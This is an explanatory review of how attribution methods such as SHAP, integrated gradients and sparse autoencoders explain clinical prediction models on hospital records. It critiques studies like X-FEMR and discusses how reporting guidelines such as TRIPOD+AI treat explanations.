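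Scores can change from one training run to the next and still describe each model correctly. When diabetes and metformin always occur together, one run may produce a model that relies on the diagnosis and the next may produce one that relies on the drug. Faithful scores would have to differ between the two models. Madsen and colleagues describe this as a deeper problem for explanation, because models with indistinguishable accuracy can have contradictory attributions for the same input. A doctor who receives only one of those models would not know that an equally accurate one might have produced different scores.

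### Six methods on hospital records

The most direct comparison for health-record models is *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The models predicted death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) from diagnosis codes, laboratory results and the time between events in MIMIC-IV, a public critical-care database. The datasets ranged from 137,778 patients for the mortality task to 220,853 samples for length of stay.

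Three models were trained for each of three tasks, giving nine combinations of model and task. StageNet is a recurrent network, which processes a patient's history step by step and updates a summary as it goes. StageAttn adds an attention layer to StageNet, in which each entry's representation draws on other entries to varying degrees. The third model is a transformer, which relies on attention throughout.

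The researchers compared six attribution methods with random scores on about 1,000 randomly selected samples. The six included integrated gradients with 50 steps, KernelSHAP, LIME, DeepLIFT and GIM. LIME fitted a simple linear model to the outputs for 200 altered versions of each record. DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference back through the network one layer at a time, and GIM adjusts gradients to account for how attention compensates when an entry changes.

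The sixth method, by Chefer and colleagues, weights each attention value by the gradient of the output with respect to that value, then combines the results. Attention that barely affects the output therefore contributes little to the score. The method needs attention layers, so the researchers could use it in only six of the nine combinations.

They ranked the methods by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). In the example with five codes, this gives 0.135 for furosemide and the peptide test and 0.078 for diabetes and furosemide, so the formula favours the pair with better comprehensiveness. The results were:

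| Method | Beat random scores | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that gradient-weighted attention is the most faithful method. It won four of six comparisons, which is weak evidence, since a fair coin would land heads at least four times in six about 34% of the time. One of its losses was on the transformer's length-of-stay predictions, and that model was right only 24% of the time, compared with 58% or more for the other two. Elsewhere the paper calls the two methods comparably faithful, which fits the results better.

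The methods differ much more clearly in speed. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions would take 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 hours with LIME. They describe integrated gradients as 36% faster than LIME, which implies 41 to 47 hours. Gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times as fast as integrated gradients, so it might take around three hours. They recommend against KernelSHAP and LIME for deep clinical models, but this advice does not apply to TreeSHAP on XGBoost models.

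Weighting the attention by gradients seems to matter. Yeo and colleagues tested attention without gradients on other models, using MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, and found it less faithful than integrated gradients on three of the four models where they could compare the two.

The study by Fan and colleagues offers some support for using integrated gradients on a model like BERT-LER, but it did not test that model. They also do not say what replaced the deleted entries in their deletion tests, so a reader cannot tell how closely the altered records resembled the training data. Beating random scores is a low standard, and LIME failed to meet it in three combinations. Clinical papers still often present LIME explanations without testing them.

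### Why methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used more than one attribution method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared most about which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought that the sizes of scores from different methods were not comparable.

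The researchers turned these concerns into measures such as feature agreement, the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. They compared six explanation methods on eight models and four datasets and found frequent disagreement. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as a median rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement but did not establish its causes. Sarpong and Commey trace much of it to five choices in the methods: what it means for an input to be missing, which reference to use, which path to follow from the reference to the record, which altered records to sample, and how to pass credit back through the layers of a network. For example, LIME's scores depend on the altered records, and DeepLIFT's depend on the rule for passing credit back.

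Two exact methods can therefore disagree about a model that an analyst understands completely. In the example with five codes, suppose one method scores each code by how much the output falls when only that code is deleted. Diabetes scores 0.08 and hypertension 0.02. Furosemide and the peptide test both score zero, because deleting one has no effect while the other is present. This method's top two codes are diabetes and hypertension, whereas the Shapley values rank diabetes first and furosemide or the peptide test second. Feature agreement is one half, because the methods share only one of their top two codes.

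The zero for furosemide is correct for a doctor asking whether deleting that entry would lower the prediction, but it would mislead a developer asking whether the model uses furosemide at all. Choosing the attribution method to suit the question resolves this disagreement, but practitioners seldom do so. When Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the data scientists used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they didn't know what to do.

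Checking whether several methods agree is not a safe alternative, because they can agree with one another and still be poor guides to what an intervention will do. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment on GPT-2 Small, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method had rank correlations with one another of 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the measured sizes of intervention effects were at most 0.28, and none of the methods significantly predicted the direction of those effects. Part of this gap may come from the design, because the methods explained a small classifier trained on GPT-2's internal features, while the researchers measured the effects on GPT-2's own output.

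### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attribution scores can show how a model's output would change if one input moved a little from its current value, such as whether a slightly lower blood pressure would raise or lower the predicted risk. It proves that, for a broad class of models, certain attribution scores cannot guarantee a better answer than random guessing.

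The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference output. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

To see how the problem arises, suppose two models have blood pressure as their only input. Both give a log-odds 0.5 higher at the patient's pressure of 160 than at the reference pressure of 120. One model's log-odds rises steadily from 120 to 160, while the other's rises by 0.7 between 120 and 150, then falls by 0.2 between 150 and 160.

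Blood pressure is the only input, so any complete method must give it a score of +0.5 in both models. Yet if the patient's pressure dropped to 155, the output would fall by about 0.06 in the first model and rise by 0.1 in the second. Readers cannot tell from the score which would happen. If the method is also linear, the same is true of models with many inputs, because adding separate functions of age or cholesterol does not change the score for blood pressure.

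Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of sensitivity and specificity, which doctors use for diagnostic tests. A user looks at the scores and decides whether the model's output is rising or falling. Sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed rates of correct decisions for the two kinds of model. Tossing a coin instead gives rates that add up to 1, and the theorem shows that no rule based on the scores can guarantee a higher total.

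The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, so it does not show that scores mislead for most models that hospitals use. But scores also failed on average in a mathematical analysis of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the input must have a continuous range of values, although Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof also works for inputs with more than a few distinct values. The reference must also include values outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the class of models must be flexible enough to include models whose outputs bend in the required ways. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this assumption, but linear models do not.

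A blood pressure reading meets the first assumption, and a laboratory result sorted into ten bands most likely does too, but a diagnosis code that is either present or absent does not. If a model adds up its codes, a code's score against an empty entry equals the effect of deleting it. But models also combine codes, so a code's score can still be misleading. In the example with five codes, deleting furosemide has no effect even though its Shapley value is 0.075, and this does not depend on the theorem.

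*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for much simpler functions, where a single group of correlated inputs is enough to make ordinary attribution fail. It proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. In the example, furosemide and the peptide test get a score of 0.15 as a group, exactly how much the output falls when an analyst deletes both. For a real record, someone still has to decide which codes to group together.

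The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues limits what a user can infer from complete and linear scores about a model's response to a change in one input. Sarpong and Commey overstate it when they describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

As a simple alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and running the model repeatedly. To learn how the output responds to blood pressure, an analyst can enter values from 140 to 180 in steps of five and compare the nine outputs. Gradients remain reliable for very small changes, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

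As a medical example, they cite a study of clinical trials that used Shapley values to judge which rules for admitting patients could be dropped. The study concluded that rules with values near zero had no effect on the trial's overall result for survival. A value near zero does not guarantee that a rule has no effect, but recalculating the result without the rule would test this directly.

Testing every combination of codes with repeated runs soon becomes impractical, because a record with 500 codes already has 124,750 pairs. The analyst also has to choose realistic changes, as in any deletion test.

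### Dependence on inputs and steps inside the model

Even perfectly faithful attribution scores show only how a model's output depends on its inputs. Papers often describe them as revealing the model's "reasoning", but the scores do not show the steps the model takes to compute the output.

In the example with five codes, one network could have an internal unit that becomes active when the record contains furosemide, the peptide test or both, and add 0.15 when that unit is active. Another network could add 0.15 for each of these two codes and subtract 0.15 when both are present. Only the first has something like an internal sign of a fluid problem, but the two networks have the same Shapley values because their outputs are the same for every record. Integrated gradients also give equal scores to any two networks that compute the same function, a property called implementation invariance.

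This limit matters to anyone predicting how a model will behave in a new setting. If a hospital introduces a new diuretic, the scores for existing codes give a developer no reason to expect either network to treat it as another sign of a fluid problem.

Looking inside the network may help. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect diabetes from a model's internal numbers. But Madsen and colleagues point out that a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model ignores that information when it makes its prediction.

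### Sparse autoencoders on health-record models

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a small set of active features chosen from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) applied this technique to FlatASCEND, a small transformer that reads coded health records. FlatASCEND produces 384 numbers at each token. The autoencoder converts them into 3,072 features, keeps the 16 with the largest values, and reconstructs an approximation of the original numbers from those.

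In outpatient records, 45.7% of features at the model's input layer responded to only one type of token. At layer 6, only 0.5% did, and the average feature responded to about 30 types. One layer-6 feature from the intensive-care data responded to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, which doctors use together to sedate patients on ventilators. An attribution method would score these drugs separately, but the feature suggests that the model represents them partly as a single pattern of treatment.

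The checks on these features were much less encouraging. The researchers trained the autoencoder three times from different random starts, and only 21% of layer-6 features recurred. They advise readers to treat individual features as illustrations.

They also tested whether particular features affected the model's behaviour. Warfarin slows clotting and so raises a blood measure called INR, and FlatASCEND partly reproduces this effect when it generates simulated patient histories. The researchers suppressed features linked to a high INR and measured whether warfarin's effect shrank. In the experiment with the largest change, the effect fell by 0.140, compared with an average of 0.055 when they suppressed random sets of features of the same size. But some random sets reduced the effect by about as much, and none of the four experiments gave a significant result.

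The features also lost information. When a simple classifier predicted death from the first 48 hours of a MIMIC-IV record, its ROC-AUC was 0.836 with the autoencoder's features, 0.914 with the model's original numbers, and 0.864 with token counts. In a second intensive-care database the loss was small, with 0.871 for the features and 0.880 for the original numbers. An explanation based on the features would have left out some of the model's information about the MIMIC-IV patients.

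*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* reports better results from another transformer trained on MIMIC-IV. Some features appeared to match known clinical syndromes, and the researchers compared them with groups of diagnoses they had held back. They also used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal numbers during one run with numbers from another run, and found measurable effects on later features. Patching is the more relevant check of the model's internal steps, because a feature can match a diagnosis without affecting anything.

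Yeo and colleagues built a version for intensive-care data in which each feature has a time window and a short list of measurements. In deletion tests, it was more faithful than integrated gradients on four of five models. On the fifth it was much less faithful, scoring 0.016 compared with 0.067. Some advantage was expected, because the software that selects features for each patient was trained to pick ones whose removal changes the prediction, which is close to what the test measures.

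Their features were fairly stable when they retrained the whole system, with 77% overlap in the measurements involved. Sainsbury and colleagues' 21% counts features that passed a similarity threshold, so the two figures are not comparable. Removing features in order of importance worsened predictions more than removing them in random order, which is evidence that the model depends on them.

A language model wrote the features' labels. Four clinicians gave these labels average ratings of 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5, but the ratings measure only how plausible the labels seemed. Much of the resulting explanations' advantage over ordinary attribution scores came from the labels, and without them the explanations were no longer clearly better.

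Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, applied sparse autoencoders to models that read discharge notes instead of codes. They suppressed features that responded to templates and separators, then scored the remaining features by their effect on a prediction of death within 30 days. On 30 documents, the features' ranking by score correlated at 0.976 with their ranking by the measured effect of removing each one. This is strong evidence that the scores agree with the effects of removing features, although the sample was small.

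Removing a feature does not test its name, which again came from a language model. Sainsbury and colleagues describe one feature as high troponin, a sign of heart damage, with a high white cell count. Even if removing that feature changed a prediction exactly as expected, the name could be wrong. Running the model on patients with high troponin and a normal white cell count would show whether the feature requires both.

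## Testing the clinical claims drawn from scores

Deletion tests and similar experiments can show whether attribution scores describe the model, but papers more often compare the scores with medical knowledge. They list the highest-ranking entries, note that most are known risk factors, and treat the agreement as support for the model. The BERT-LER paper checks its asthma rankings this way.

### Agreement with known risk factors

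An analyst could pass a check against medical knowledge without running the model. If she copied the risk factors for heart failure from a textbook and gave each one a score, the list would pass, but it would be the same for every model.

Suppose a heart-failure model relies mainly on whether staff took a blood sample at 3 a.m., because doctors seldom order night-time tests for patients who are well. Faithful scores would rank the time of the sample first, and a cardiologist might dismiss them as absurd. The cardiologist would accept unfaithful scores that ranked hypertension and diabetes first, and the hospital would not discover what the model had learned. In a real case, the pneumonia model linked asthma to low risk, so an explanation showing that link was implausible but described the model correctly.

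Sarpong and Commey make the same objection to tests that compare scores with human annotations. A method can match the annotations perfectly even if the model relies on something else.

Reviewers can also find a reason for almost any ranking once they have seen it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model developed with data from 52,554 intensive-care patients to predict *E. coli* infection. Its most influential inputs were sex, age, sepsis, sedative use and potassium. If sedatives raised the predicted risk, a reviewer could explain that sedated patients often have catheters, which can let bacteria in. If sedatives lowered it, she could explain that staff watch sedated patients closely. Because she could explain either result, her review could not show that the model was wrong.

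Zhang and colleagues also recommend repeating the SHAP calculation on 1,000 resampled versions of the data and failing a model if its top predictors change rank substantially. The list copied from a textbook would also pass this test, because its ranking would be the same for every resample.

Checking whether scores are plausible is more useful if clinicians write down what they expect before they see the scores, including the direction of each effect and any entries that would worry them. Developers can then investigate the specific scores that differ from those expectations, though scores that match also need testing.

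### X-FEMR and its surrogate model

*X-FEMR* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tries to quantify plausibility. It studies CLMBR-T-Base, a health-record foundation model with 141 million parameters, trained on 2.57 million patient records from Stanford Medicine. The two tasks are to predict, at 11:59 p.m. on the day of admission, whether a patient will stay at least seven days and whether the patient will move to intensive care.

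Huang and colleagues applied SHAP to a surrogate, a much smaller transformer trained to imitate CLMBR-T-Base's predictions, rather than to CLMBR-T-Base itself. For each event in a record, the surrogate receives the medical code, any numeric value, any text, and the time remaining until the prediction. They trained one version on CLMBR-T-Base's probabilities and another on its yes-or-no predictions, with a cut-off of 0.5, and used the second for the explanations.

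| | Long stay | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 5,257 | 4,868 |
| Records with the outcome | 1,274 (24.2%) | 213 (4.4%) |
| ROC-AUC of CLMBR-T-Base | 0.705 | 0.728 |
| ROC-AUC of the surrogate | 0.764 | 0.824 |
| Share of positive cases the surrogate found | 60% | 25% |
| Share of the surrogate's positive predictions that were right | 41% | 100% |
| Clinical validated events ratio | 0.309 | 0.272 |

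The paper's methods section gives cohort sizes of 4,868 for long stays and 5,275 for intensive care, which differ from those in the table. Only the table's sizes reproduce the accuracies that the paper reports for CLMBR-T-Base.

The abstract describes the surrogate as a close approximation, but the paper does not specify whether the surrogate was scored against CLMBR-T-Base's predictions or against what happened to patients. The intensive-care results fit the first possibility. The test set had about 487 records, and the reported accuracy of 99.4% implies four positive cases, of which the surrogate found one. Real transfers to intensive care would have given about 21 positive cases. CLMBR-T-Base's predictions would have given about five, because it predicted a transfer for only 48 of all 4,868 records.

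On this reading, the surrogate missed three of the four positive predictions it was supposed to imitate. Its accuracy is uninformative, because a surrogate that never predicted a transfer would have been right 99.2% of the time. It was also trained on fewer than 40 positive examples. For long stays, it missed two in five of CLMBR-T-Base's positive predictions, and most of its own positive predictions did not match CLMBR-T-Base's.

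On the second reading, the figures measure how well the surrogate predicts outcomes, not how well it imitates CLMBR-T-Base. Huang and colleagues treat the surrogate's better results on long stays as evidence of a reliable approximation. But two equally accurate models can make mistakes about different patients, and a good imitation would reproduce the original's mistakes. In their discussion, Huang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between the two models as a limitation.

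### The gap between a surrogate and the original

A surrogate can match the original model's predictions for every patient and still rely on different inputs. If diabetes and metformin always occur together, for example, the original model could rely on the diagnosis and the surrogate on the drug. SHAP would correctly credit metformin in the surrogate, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the original model used it.

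A clinical claim based on a surrogate depends on whether the scores describe the surrogate and whether the surrogate uses the same entries as the original model. In X-FEMR, the second condition cannot hold for every record because the surrogate reads at most 2,048 events, while the average record has about 2,400 and the longest has 7,888. If CLMBR-T-Base relied on an event that the surrogate never received, SHAP could not give that event a score.

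Surrogates are useful when a hospital can see a model's predictions but not its internal calculations. CLMBR-T-Base's weights are public, so researchers could apply integrated gradients to it directly. Huang and colleagues avoid that method because it can give inconsistent explanations, but using a surrogate adds another source of error.

The most direct check would be to delete the surrogate's highest-scoring events from the records and run CLMBR-T-Base again. If its predictions changed no more than they would after random deletions, the surrogate's scores would be a poor guide to the original model.

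### A ratio that ignores the scores

To measure agreement with clinical knowledge, Huang and colleagues compiled a list of "clinically validated" codes for each task. The intensive-care list comes mainly from the National Early Warning Score, which combines vital signs such as heart rate, temperature and breathing rate. They then calculated

R = Σ c(f) over listed codes / Σ c(f) over all codes from the SHAP analysis

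where c(f) is the number of times code f occurs. For long stays, listed codes accounted for 2,257 of 7,296 events, which gives 0.309. For intensive care, they accounted for 1,985 of 7,305, which gives 0.272. Huang and colleagues interpret these ratios as evidence that the explanations align well with clinical knowledge.

Once SHAP has identified a code, the formula for R does not use the size or sign of the code's scores. Suppose heart rate occurs 300 times with a score of 0.001 each time, and troponin occurs 10 times with a score of 0.5 each time. If heart rate is on the list and troponin is not, R is 300/310, or 0.97. Yet heart rate accounts for 0.3 of the total score of 5.3, or about 6%.

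Common codes can therefore dominate the ratio. Hospital staff measure vital signs many times during a stay. Four vital signs (heart rate, systolic blood pressure, temperature and breathing rate) accounted for 1,801 of the 2,257 listed events for long stays.

The ratio also needs a comparison with chance. A ratio of 0.31 is about three times what random selection would give if listed codes make up 10% of all the events in patients' records, but it is no better than random if they make up 31%, and worse than random if they make up half. Huang and colleagues do not report this percentage or explain how they selected the 7,296 events, which together equal only about three records of average length.

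An analyst could get a fair comparison by shuffling the scores among the events within each record, selecting events by the same rule, and recalculating the ratio. Repeating this 1,000 times would show how often chance alone produced a ratio of 0.31 or more.

The choice of listed codes matters too. The list for long stays gives the code for patients' diagnoses only as "ICD-10-CM", the American version of ICD-10. If that entry is taken literally, any diagnosis in the system, such as a sprained ankle, would count as clinically validated. Diastolic blood pressure was among the five most frequent codes in both tasks but is on neither list, although few doctors would consider it less relevant than systolic pressure.

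Huang and colleagues found that numeric values and timing contributed more to the surrogate's predictions than codes and text did. The ratio counts only codes, so a heart rate of 70 and a heart rate of 150 have the same effect on it. An explanation could have the direction of every vital sign wrong and still get the same ratio.

### Matching each claim to its evidence

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) argue in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* that attribution scores alone are not a complete explanation, because they do not include a hypothesis about what the model does. In their approach, an explanation consists of a specific claim and evidence that it is true. For example, the claim might be that part of a model produces a U-shaped curve of risk by age, and the evidence might be a mathematical derivation or an experiment in which removing that part makes the curve disappear.

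This evidence concerns only the model. Merry and colleagues note that a complete and valid explanation can describe a model that is wrong about the world. They fully explain PREDICT, a New Zealand cardiovascular risk model in which taking blood pressure medication raises the predicted risk. Explaining that calculation accurately would not show that the medication is harmful.

Claims about patients need evidence of their own. The table uses a hypothetical asthma patient who uses an albuterol inhaler:

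| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Without the albuterol entries, the model's output would be lower | Delete the entries and run the model again | The output does not fall |
| Her risk of losing asthma control is 60% | Follow similar patients with this prediction | Only 45 in 100 lose control |
| A daily steroid inhaler would lower her risk | A randomised trial or trial emulation | Comparable patients do equally well without it |
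| Showing doctors the prediction helps patients | An impact study | Patients do equally well when doctors do not see it |

Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026), in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, argue that testing a model on held-out patients from the same population provides little evidence of how it will perform at other hospitals. They call for testing on data collected independently and under different conditions, and for continued monitoring, because changes in patients, diagnostic criteria and laboratory equipment can make a model less accurate over time.

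They also recommend checking calibration near the thresholds at which doctors make decisions. Suppose a clinic treats patients with a predicted risk above 10%, and 200 patients have predicted risks between 8% and 12%, averaging 10%. If 30 of them have the outcome, the observed rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 21%. The model underestimates risk near the clinic's threshold, but overestimates elsewhere could hide this in an overall average.

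The same check works for groups of patients who share a medical code. For each high-scoring code, a paper could report the number of patients who have it, their average predicted risk and their observed outcome rate. If 400 patients with a mild asthma code had an average predicted risk of 38% but only 120 (30%) lost control of their asthma, these figures would show that the model overestimates risk in this group.

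When a randomised trial to test a causal claim is impractical, researchers can imitate the trial using existing records, which is called trial emulation. For the asthma patient, they might include adults who rely on albuterol alone and compare those who start a daily steroid inhaler at a clinic visit with those who do not. Follow-up would begin at that visit for both groups. The researchers would adjust for the reasons doctors prescribed the steroid, such as recent symptoms and earlier attacks.

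The starting point matters because treatment can follow the outcome. If the researchers instead counted anyone who started the inhaler during the year as treated, a patient who had an attack in January and started the inhaler in February would count as a treated patient with an attack. This would make the inhaler look harmful even if it worked. A careful design prevents this mistake, but it doesn't prevent confounding by reasons for treatment that are missing from the records.

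Cabitza and colleagues write that very few of the thousands of published medical models have entered routine care with measurable effects on patients, costs or satisfaction. To test whether attribution scores add any benefit beyond the prediction itself, an impact study would need a group of clinicians who see the prediction without the scores.

### Rewriting a sentence about an asthma patient

Suppose that a hospital installed BERT-LER and its software displayed this sentence:

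> Heavy albuterol use is driving this patient's 60% risk of losing asthma control, so consider stepping up her treatment.

The word "driving" could mean that the albuterol entries raised the model's output, which BERT-LER's developers did not formally test, or that albuterol is making her asthma worse, which attribution scores cannot support. The 60% figure is also unsupported, because the developers trained the model on balanced data and reported no calibration results.

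In the BERT-LER study, moving a patient to a stronger level of treatment counted as losing control of her asthma. If a doctor followed the advice to move her to stronger treatment, she would count as a correct prediction even if she felt better. An impact study would therefore need a different outcome, such as emergency visits for asthma.

The developers did test how well the model ranks patients, and found an ROC-AUC of 0.682. A sentence that claims only this would be:

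> The model's output for this patient is 0.60. In testing, the model gave a higher output to a patient who later met the study's definition of lost asthma control than to one who did not about 68% of the time.

This is much less helpful to a doctor, which is a fair reflection of the evidence. Further tests would justify adding to it. The figures here are hypothetical:

| Completed test | Sentence the software could add |
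|---|---|
| Deleting her albuterol entries and running the model again | "Without the albuterol entries, the output would be 0.48." |
| Calibration at this hospital | "Of every 100 similar patients here with this output, about 50 met the definition within a year." |
| A trial of a daily steroid inhaler in patients like her | "In a trial, this treatment lowered the rate of severe attacks from 12% to 8% a year." |
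| An impact study | "Clinics that used this display had fewer emergency visits for asthma." |

The first test takes seconds and needs no attribution method, although the edited record may be unlike any in the model's training data. The sentence about the steroid inhaler would still be true if albuterol's attribution score were zero.

### What guidelines require

Authors can follow the main guidelines for prediction models without explaining the predictions. TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline by Collins and colleagues, has 27 items. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) describes what authors should report under each one, and none of the items covers attribution scores. Item 12e covers performance measures and item 14 covers fairness, although Zhang and colleagues write that both require transparent explanation.

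Several items do bear on the claims that people draw from scores:

- Item 8a covers the definition of the outcome. In some cases authors may need to confirm that they did not use any predictors to define it, which is a problem for albuterol in the BERT-LER study.
- Item 12e sets discrimination and calibration as the expected minimum, and item 23a adds confidence intervals and results for key subgroups.
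- Item 13 covers balanced training data and requires authors to describe any recalibration.
- Item 25 warns authors against interpretations that go beyond their findings.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool for judging study quality. It has 34 questions, 16 on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they evaluated it. One covers calibration, discrimination and net benefit, which weighs correct positive predictions against false alarms at a chosen threshold. No question concerns explanations, so a study could receive the best possible rating while publishing attribution scores that misrepresent its model.

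Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist covers the scores themselves. Authors should state which output they explain (such as a probability or log-odds), how they grouped the inputs, which reference they used, and how they treated missing inputs. They should report at least one sanity check, such as the random-weights test, along with one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. They should also name the known failures that might apply, such as correlated inputs.

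Sarpong and Commey's checklist is a proposal that no professional body has ratified. It does not require calibration results or evidence of benefit to patients, so authors would need to use it alongside TRIPOD+AI. It also has no specific item on how closely a surrogate matches the original model, and that match is the main weakness of X-FEMR.

Moons and colleagues recommend PROBAST+AI to regulators who review software as a medical device, and name the US Food and Drug Administration as a possible user. They describe the use of prediction models as largely unregulated. Merry and colleagues argue that without an objective test for explainability, any regulation requiring it has a weak foundation. PROBAST+AI has no question about attribution scores, so a regulator who relied on it alone would examine the evidence for a model's predicted risks but not for the scores displayed beside them.
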